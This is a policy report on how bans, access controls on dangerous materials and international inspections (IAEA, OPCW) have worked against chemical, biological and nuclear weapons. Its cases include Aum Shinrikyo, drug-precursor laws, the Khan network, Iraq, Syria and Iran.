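The ban on biological weapons did not deter the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the police did not enforce it because they did not know what the group was doing. Members tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. These attacks failed because the toxin did not work and the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain.

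Aum had more success with sarin. In June 1994 its members released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, eventually killing eight people. Local police suspected an innocent resident who kept chemicals at home. In November police found sarin residue in soil near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after Aum had released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people at the time and injuring thousands.

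Murder, kidnapping and preparation for murder were already crimes in Japan, and prosecutors later convicted Aum members of preparing for murder by building the sarin plant. But that charge required evidence of an intent to kill. If possessing sarin had been a crime in itself, the soil samples would have given the police a much simpler ground for a search. The evidence was also scattered among several prefectural police forces, and officers were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation and had little protection against poison gas. The police finally used a kidnapping in Tokyo as the basis for the March raid, and Aum attacked the subway partly to disrupt the raid.

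Within five weeks of the attack, parliament made it a crime to produce, possess or transfer sarin and similar substances. In 1996 it gave prefectural police more freedom to pursue organised crime outside their prefectures, and a 1999 law allowed security officials to inspect the premises of groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. Japan executed Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve followers in 2018. The absence of another such attack is weak evidence that the new laws work. The four months between the soil samples and the subway attack are better evidence, because an earlier law could have given the police grounds to act during that time, though it is less certain that they would have done so.

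### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council made such laws compulsory for every UN member, whichever treaties it had joined. Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to control the relevant materials, and to adopt and enforce laws that ban such groups from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons, or from attempting, assisting or financing these acts. The resolution removed any doubt that states must apply the ban on biological weapons transfers to individuals and groups within their own countries. Tuzmukhamedov notes in a UN legal commentary on the BWC that one authority had already read the convention that way.

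By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report to the committee that monitors the resolution. Legislation was less complete, with larger gaps for biological weapons than for nuclear or chemical ones. The committee records which laws each country has, but it cannot punish a country that has none, and a law it records may never have been used to prosecute anyone.

Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, propose combining these records with health reports, open-source intelligence and BWC declarations to grade each country's compliance on a scale. This is partly to distinguish countries that lack the means to comply from those unwilling to, which could direct help to poorer states. Grading would be less useful against a government that has good laws but runs a secret weapons programme, as the Soviet Union's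 1987 declaration suggests.

### Is a ban without verification worthless?

People who think so can put their case in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban prevents misuse only by making potential violators fear punishment.
2. They will not fear punishment if others are unlikely to discover the violation.
3. Without verification, others are unlikely to discover it.
4. A ban without verification therefore prevents no misuse.

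The premise about discovery is roughly right for states. The Soviet programme violated the convention for more than 14 years before Pasechnik exposed it, although the Sverdlovsk leak had raised suspicions much earlier. The premise is less true of criminal law, because police can investigate without treaty inspectors.

The argument that violators fear discovery is also sound, provided that the violation brings them some benefit. But deterrence also requires a penalty, which inspectors would not supply. After Western leaders learned of the Soviet programme, they protested for two years, and the strongest pressure they applied was a threat to withhold aid.

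The word "only" makes the argument wrong, because a ban also gives insiders a standard by which to judge their own work. That standard may have contributed to Pasechnik's distress, though a scientist could be horrified by weaponised plague without any treaty. The ban also let Western governments accuse Moscow of breaking the law, which Yeltsin eventually admitted, and the American condition on aid covered biological weapons because Moscow was bound by an agreement on them. This pressure helped to open the civilian laboratories, but it never opened the military ones.

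Some critics argue that an unverified ban is worse than none, because honest states disarm and then stop watching for cheating. Leitenberg reports that after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, arms control specialists largely assumed that biological warfare was finished, although the Soviet Union had yet to set up most of its illegal institutes. False confidence was a real harm, but the treaty did not cause the disarmament, since Britain and the United States had already given up their weapons for their own reasons.

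### Why biological weapons stayed rare

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. They have rarely been used in war, but secret programmes have been more common. Tucker estimated in about 2002 that the number of countries possessing or pursuing biological weapons had risen from five in 1975 to roughly a dozen. Such estimates rely on intelligence, which can be badly wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

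The main rival explanation is that germs have little military value because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. This is consistent with the British and American decisions to disarm before there was a treaty, but it fits poorly with the Soviet Union's enormous germ weapons effort, which it pursued despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. Aum's attempts failed because of technical difficulty, and fear of nuclear retaliation may have restrained some states.

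Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison with biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both in war, yet Iraq used chemical weapons heavily against Iran in the 1980s and is not known to have used the biological weapons it was developing by the end of that decade. Military usefulness can explain this difference more easily than a norm against both weapons can. The norm helps explain why programmes are secret. The United States published technical details of its germ munitions in 1962, but no state openly claims to have biological weapons today. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit scientists, train troops and buy equipment, and it leaves a government vulnerable to defectors.

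The ban has probably made biological weapons programmes more awkward and less common, without stopping the states that wanted them most. Nobody can say how much less common without records of governments that considered such weapons and gave them up because of the treaty. If states have held back mainly because the weapons have little military value, their restraint could weaken as biotechnology makes germs easier to produce and control.

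## Laws that control who can obtain dangerous materials and equipment

Aum Shinrikyo bought the ingredients for its sarin through companies it controlled. A ban on sarin alone would not have stopped those sales, because the ingredients had lawful uses. Access controls apply earlier, when someone tries to buy materials or equipment. They include licences, limits on how much a customer may buy, and requirements that sellers keep records or report suspicious orders.

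### What sellers and buyers must do

| Rule | What the seller must do | What the buyer must do | A common way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Sell only to licence holders | Apply to an authority and explain the intended use | Buy through a licensed front company |
| Background check | Wait for the authority's answer | Let the authority search police records | Send someone with a clean record |
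| Purchase limit | Refuse sales above a set amount | Buy less at a time | Visit several shops |
| Record-keeping | Write down the name, product and quantity | Show identification | Act before anyone reads the record |
| Suspicious-order report | Tell the police about odd purchases | Nothing | Prepare a plausible story |
| Export control | Get government permission before shipping | State who will use the goods and for what | Ship through a third country |

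Most laws combine several of these rules. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes an American law that took effect in 1989 and covered precursors, the chemicals from which people make illegal drugs. Manufacturers and traders had to keep records, report losses and questionable deals, and give 15 days' notice of large imports or exports. Officials could suspend a shipment or disqualify a customer. In 2006 another federal law extended strict controls to cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. Shops had to limit daily and monthly sales, keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and log each buyer's name and address. Governments use similar tools for dangerous pathogens, and synthesis screening applies them to made-to-order DNA.

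### When access control can work

A material is easiest to control when it has few suppliers. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) points out that making pseudoephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Regulators therefore have relatively few factories to watch. Bomb ingredients are much harder to control because many are household products. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) cites market research in one country which found that many retailers did not know they sold these ingredients.

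For these laws to work, the controlled product must also be hard to replace. Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* They report that heroin became scarcer for two to five years after the American law of 1989. Shortages of methamphetamine usually ended sooner, which they attribute to methamphetamine producers being able to change their ingredients or move elsewhere more easily.

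A purchase limit can be enforced only if someone can total what each customer buys from different sellers. A customer limited to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month can collect 90 grams from ten pharmacies that don't share records. Queensland, Australia, began linking its pharmacies' records in 2005, but studies found no consistent fall in the production of methamphetamine, which can be made from pseudoephedrine.

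Finally, the rules need to cover the whole market. The 1989 American law regulated pseudoephedrine and a related chemical, ephedrine, in bulk powder but not in tablets. Later laws covered some tablets, then combination medicines, but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues report that producers switched each time to a source that was still unregulated. European legislators are still closing such gaps. In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules that would make online marketplaces verify a seller's authorisation before listing certain drug ingredients, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The draft would also ban "designer precursors", which chemists create to get round existing controls.

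### How researchers measure displacement

A simple measure of displacement compares what a control prevents on one route with what it adds on others:

**displacement rate = rise on other routes because of the control ÷ fall on the restricted route**

Suppose a ban cuts poisonings with one product from 100 a year to 40, while poisonings with other products rise from 50 to 65. The displacement rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, and the ban prevents 45 poisonings a year. But if poisonings with the other products would have reached 60 anyway, the ban added only five, and the rate is about 8%. Researchers therefore have to estimate how poisonings with each product would have changed without the ban.

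Regulators often cannot see every route by which people obtain restricted materials, particularly when trade moves abroad, so measuring the final harm is safer than measuring activity on the restricted route. Between 2014 and 2024, seizures of methamphetamine precursors fell by 85% worldwide and the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%, yet seizures of the drug itself tripled. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), attributes the contrast to larger laboratories, moves to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of "laboratory". Totals can also mislead, because a trade can change while its volume stays the same. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), by University of Virginia researchers, found that the volume of shipments had stayed broadly stable since 2020 while the routes,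 companies and types of chemical had all changed.

### Methamphetamine in the United States

In 1995 the American authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the shortage that followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to methamphetamine fell by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%, but the economists found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

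The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to return to near theirs. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change at the same time, so a general fall in drug use is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to tell which measure caused the disruption, because a new federal law on ephedrine tablets took effect in August 1995. In their review, Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray count the law and the closure as separate successes, but both may largely reflect the same effect.

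Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted pharmacy sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had one with states that did not yet. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the researchers found no change in the drug's purity-adjusted price, in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or in drug arrests. People apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere. The laws still did some good, because fewer home laboratories meant less toxic waste.

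A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, measured the displacement. The controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico then grew from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the border, which offset 62% to 83% of the price rise the controls would otherwise have caused. By 2010 most methamphetamine in the United States was made by a method based on a different chemical, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*.

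Across the 26 studies, Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective. The other 23 mostly targeted chemicals that producers did not use, affected only small producers, or left another source open. The tally is rough because it counts a brief local dip the same as a national shortage lasting years. Nearly all the studies track an outcome over time and look for a change when a law takes effect. The reviewers thought that unrelated events could well have affected the results of seven of them. Many of the favourable results also come from one team, led by James Cunningham, which Giommoni criticises for neglecting other explanations and for not explaining why similar laws had such uneven effects. None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl.

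### Pesticides and painkillers

Restrictions on common means of suicide provide some of the best evidence that making dangerous materials harder to obtain can save lives. In 1995 Sri Lanka had the world's highest suicide rate, about 47 deaths per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused most of them. Between 2008 and 2011 the government phased out three pesticides. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that suicides by all methods fell by 21% in 2011–2015. Suicides by other methods rose, but by much less than pesticide suicides fell.

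The timing is not conclusive, because *Prospective policy analysis* records that the suicide rate had already dropped to 24 per 100,000 by 2005. Hospital data strengthen the case. In *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, the share of pesticide patients who died was lowest after the bans, and deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to make up the difference. A ban can therefore save lives even if people still attempt suicide, provided they use something less deadly. Some pesticide suicides did shift to products that were not banned. According to *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, two insecticides still on sale accounted for 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study and 56% in 2011–2016.

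Britain's restriction on paracetamol was milder, and its effect is less certain. From September 1998, ordinary shops could sell packs of at most 16 tablets and pharmacies packs of at most 32. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, report that paracetamol deaths in England and Wales fell 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the change to 154 in the six years after. But the study that produced these figures, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared them with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the new packs caused the fall. Researchers saw no such benefits in Scotland either, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*.

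Part of the difference may be that Sri Lanka removed the most dangerous products from sale, while Britain only limited how much people could buy at once. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* notes that people often took tablets they already had at home.

### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Since September 2014 the European Union has restricted public access to certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Under the original law, each country could ban sales to the public, license buyers or, for a few substances, register each sale. Shops also had to report suspicious transactions. By 2018, twelve countries had banned all the restricted substances, eight licensed them all and eight used a mixture. Countries that issued licences granted between 1% and 86% of applications.

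Registering purchases proved a poor way to prevent attacks. The European Commission reports many cases in which investigators discovered after an attack that the terrorists had bought ingredients under their real names. An attacker who expects to die has little reason to hide their identity. Reporting has worked better in at least one case, in 2015, when a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt.

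That case history is useful, but the wider evaluation has very little evidence behind it. Attacks with home-made explosives and deaths from them increased after 2013, although some countries recorded fewer police cases involving the chemicals. It is hard to judge the law's effect from either trend, because the terrorist threat changed over the same period. Much of the relevant information is secret, and only 24 of the 273 businesses surveyed replied. The evaluators also checked large online retailers and found almost none of the restricted substances on sale. This is direct evidence of compliance, but the sample was too small to represent the market.

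The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the original law and ended registration as an alternative to a ban or a licence. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* lists 2 February 2026 as the deadline for the required evaluation. The Commission was still working on the evaluation in November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

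### The Khan network and export controls

Under export controls, a company that wants to ship a listed item applies for a licence, and officials decide whether they believe what it says about the buyer and the intended use. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how much this system could miss. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines used for enrichment, along with the names of firms that supplied the parts.

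Pakistan then bought parts from Western companies, often lawfully because the items were not on any export-control list. When Britain restricted exports of a type of power supply that centrifuges need, Pakistani agents turned to Canada for components to build it. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They had parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive export-control law, and shipped them through Dubai. The Malaysian manufacturer said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

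Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officers, exposed the network. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the seizure of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. He received a pardon and spent several years under house arrest.

The exposure of Khan's nuclear smuggling network led governments to close some of the gaps in export controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, two months after Khan confessed, required every UN member to control exports of weapons-related materials. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, also adopted "catch-all" controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that it is for a nuclear weapon. Pakistan passed an export-control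 law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. No comparable network has come to light since, but this is weak evidence that the controls work, because Khan's network operated for well over a decade before it was exposed. Governments now also use export controls to restrict the sale of AI chips.

### Does friction stop determined people?

In most of the paracetamol overdoses that researchers asked about, the person had considered the overdose only briefly, so an obstacle can save a life by lasting until the crisis passes. Someone who has spent months planning a bombing can try another shop the next week, so the suicide evidence does not show that inconvenience will stop attackers as well.

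A determined plotter who cannot buy the usual ingredient may lack the knowledge, skill or patience to use an alternative, and each further purchase gives another shopkeeper a chance to call the police. Evidence from the drug trade probably overstates how well such a person would adapt, because traffickers have income, staff and years of practice that a lone plotter usually lacks. Even in that trade, the American pharmacy laws reduced the number of small laboratories the most.

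The evidence against the inference is mostly about people who did adapt. The European Commission describes buyers who varied the timing, method and quantity of their purchases to avoid being reported, or falsely claimed a professional use. Controls may also shift the trade to more capable offenders. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no reduction in arrests or non-fatal poisonings when the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine ingredients. It suggests that the trade moved to organised groups, which bought their ingredients in neighbouring countries.

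A temporary shortage of methamphetamine reduces harm while it lasts, but delaying an attack helps only if the plotter gives up, fails or comes to police attention in the meantime. Suppose a control delays a determined plotter by a year. If the police have a 5% chance of discovering the plot each month, they have a 46% chance of discovering it within the year. If the monthly chance is 0.5%, the chance over the year is only 6%. Much of the value of access control against determined people therefore depends on whether anyone reads the shops' reports and follows them up.

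## International inspection of nuclear and chemical sites

International inspectors can visit sites in person, while officials who license exports usually have only the buyer's word for what will happen to the goods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 on-site checks and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does similar work on chemical weapons. Both are much better at checking sites a government has declared than at finding hidden ones.

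### How a nuclear inspection works

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept IAEA "safeguards", the agency's name for its inspections and related checks. Each government first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant. Inspectors then compare the plant with its design, looking for any route by which someone could remove material unseen.

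The next step is bookkeeping:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

If a site starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 306 kg, 4 kg is missing. That would be alarming in a store of sealed containers, but it may be a measurement error in a plant that dissolves spent reactor fuel. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, so inspectors cannot be sure from the books alone that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

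The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Critics have argued that skilled designers need only about an eighth as much. Timely detection means discovering that material is missing before a state could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb, and the time available depends on the material's form. The IAEA measures uranium by its content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and uranium is "highly enriched" at 20% or more.

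| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in spent fuel | As for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the metal parts between two monthly checks, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

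Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A seal shows them whether someone has opened a container, though it will not keep a determined person out. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a break, inspectors can trust their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

During a visit, inspectors count the items in a store, measure some of them and send small samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up microscopic particles of uranium. A laboratory can measure how highly enriched these particles are, which may reveal work the government never declared.

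The IAEA aims to draw a conclusion about each country every year. In 2024 it did so for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old type of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that gives the agency too little information. When inspectors cannot resolve a serious problem, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

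### What a random check can find

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Imagine a store with 100 containers, five of which the operator has emptied and refilled with something worthless. An inspector who checks 20 containers misses the fraud only if all five are among the other 80:

**chance of missing all five = 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 32%**

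The inspector therefore finds at least one about 68% of the time. Checking 45 containers raises this to about 95% but takes more than twice as much work.

Smaller containers also make cheating easier to detect, because a cheat must empty more of them to get a significant quantity. If each holds 2 kg of plutonium, the cheat needs to empty only four, and 20 checks detect this about 60% of the time. If each holds half a kilogram, the cheat must empty 16, and 20 checks detect this about 98% of the time.

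These figures assume that the operator cannot predict which containers the inspector will choose, and that checking a fake always detects it. If the instrument detects a fake only half the time, perhaps because the operator removed just part of the contents, the chance that 20 checks detect the original fraud falls from 68% to about 41%. Operators can also borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have left, which is one reason to inspect several plants at once.

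An inspector who checks all 100 containers at a declared site has no chance of finding stolen plutonium that came from an undeclared reactor and is stored in an undeclared warehouse.

### The inspection game

Whether a state cheats depends partly on how often it expects inspectors to visit, and where inspectors go depends partly on how likely they think cheating is. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher analysed an early version in 1962 at RAND, an American research organisation, with arms control in mind.

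In a simple version, cheating undetected is worth 1 to a state and being caught costs it 4. A visit costs the inspectorate 1, a missed violation costs it 10, and a visit always reveals cheating. If inspectors never came, the state would cheat. If the state always cheated, inspectors would always come, and the state would then stop. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour only when both are unpredictable, at these rates:

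**chance of a visit = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%**

**chance of cheating = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%**

The state's expected gain from cheating is zero when the chance of a visit is 20%, and a visit saves the inspectorate as much as it costs, on average, when the chance of cheating is 10%.

Heavier punishment does not reduce cheating in this model. If the state loses 9 instead of 4 when caught, inspectors visit only 10% of the time and the state still cheats 10% of the time. Cheaper visits do reduce it, because inspectors are then willing to come even when they have little suspicion.

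Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that inspectors can do even better by committing to a strategy in advance. If they commit to visiting 21% of the time, at moments the state cannot predict, the state's best choice is never to cheat. The IAEA's detection goals are a commitment of this kind because they set the amount of checking before anyone suspects cheating.

The required inspection rate rises quickly when the assumptions weaken. If a visit reveals cheating only 68% of the time, inspectors must visit more than 29% of the time. If allies on the Security Council will protect the state, reducing its penalty for being caught to 0.25, they must visit more than 80% of the time.

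### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to make a single bomb from highly enriched uranium, which it planned to extract from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The bombing of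 Iraq in January 1991 stopped the work.

A separate UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also found that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme. Inspectors can evidently uncover a lot when they have very wide powers, help from foreign intelligence and years to work, but Iraq accepted these terms only because it had lost a war and was under sanctions.

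The IAEA had been checking whether declarations were correct, and Iraq showed that it also had to check whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a programme of reforms that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to a country's existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and certain nuclear research, even if no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors gain access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and may take wipe samples there. For most places outside declared nuclear sites, they still need a reason to request access, such as an inconsistency in the declaration.

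Nuclear Engineering International reports that 137 states with comprehensive safeguards had an Additional Protocol in force by 2024. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion means that inspectors looked for a secret programme and found no sign of one, which does not prove that none exists.

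### North Korea, Libya and Syria

North Korea is the best example of inspectors detecting cheating by measurement. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Radioactive material changes composition as it ages, and the inspectors' samples indicated several operations over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like hidden waste sites. When the IAEA asked to inspect two of them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The crisis led to a 1994 deal that froze its plutonium production for eight years.

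Inspectors failed to notice that Libya was buying centrifuges from the Khan network. After the network was exposed, they helped establish what Libya had bought, and they discovered undeclared experiments dating back to the 1980s. Because Libya had decided to cooperate, they could check its account against documents, equipment and suppliers in other countries.

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in Syria. The United States later said the building had been a reactor built with North Korean help. The IAEA had not known about it. Syria cleared away the ruins and allowed inspectors to visit once, in June 2008, when they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, a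 new government gave inspectors wider access, and their samples from a related site contained more uranium particles.

### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to supply the plant's design until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon discovered that Iran had imported uranium and tested centrifuges without reporting either. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. It stopped applying both this rule and the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

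Inspectors also found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, sometimes following leads from Israeli intelligence. In May 2025 the IAEA assessed that three of these sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

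By then Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, this amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 its inspectors had not seen the uranium for 17 months.

Access improved briefly in autumn 2025, when inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station and four undamaged facilities in Tehran. In November, Iran cancelled the agreement that had allowed these visits. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. It has since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that the agency does not know how much enriched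 uranium Iran has or where it is. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks. Satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. According to The Jerusalem Post, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in September that the agency could not meet its safeguards responsibilities at Iran's declared facilities.

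On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Council imposed sanctions after the previous one, in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely this time because Russia and China, which can veto it, opposed the Board's decision. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) supported the report partly on the ground that the IAEA's statute requires it.

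Iran says it cannot discuss renewed monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also fears that outsiders will misuse confidential information about its programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran has also accused the agency's leadership of bias, according to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026).

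Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, and a government that had moved the uranium to a secret plant would also refuse them. But Iran's complaint points to a real weakness in the system. Seven of the facilities damaged in June 2025 held material that Iran had declared and had been inspected for years, so other governments may decide that declaring a plant makes it a target.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

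The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of these each year.

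Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of them American or Russian. The United States destroyed the last of this stock in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The evidence is unusually direct because inspectors were present when the weapons were destroyed, but it covers only what governments declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

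The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections to look for hidden weapons. Any member can demand a prompt inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and might face a demand to open its own sites in return. A guilty state would also look innocent if inspectors found nothing, perhaps because it had cleaned up in time. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably less with each decade in which no member requests one.

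Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which an international operation removed from the country by June 2014, during the civil war. But Assad's government had kept some of its capability. UN and OPCW investigators found it responsible for another sarin attack in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, and for several attacks with chlorine, an industrial chemical that is less deadly and much easier to obtain. Russia blocked renewal of the joint investigation. OPCW staff spent a decade questioning gaps in Syria's declaration, and after Assad fell they learned that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, compared with the fewer than 30 he had declared.

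Removing Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons very likely saved lives, because the government went on using such weapons and would otherwise have had far more sarin. Inspection helped remove them even though the government remained dishonest. The threat of force also mattered, because Syria had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention until it faced possible air strikes.

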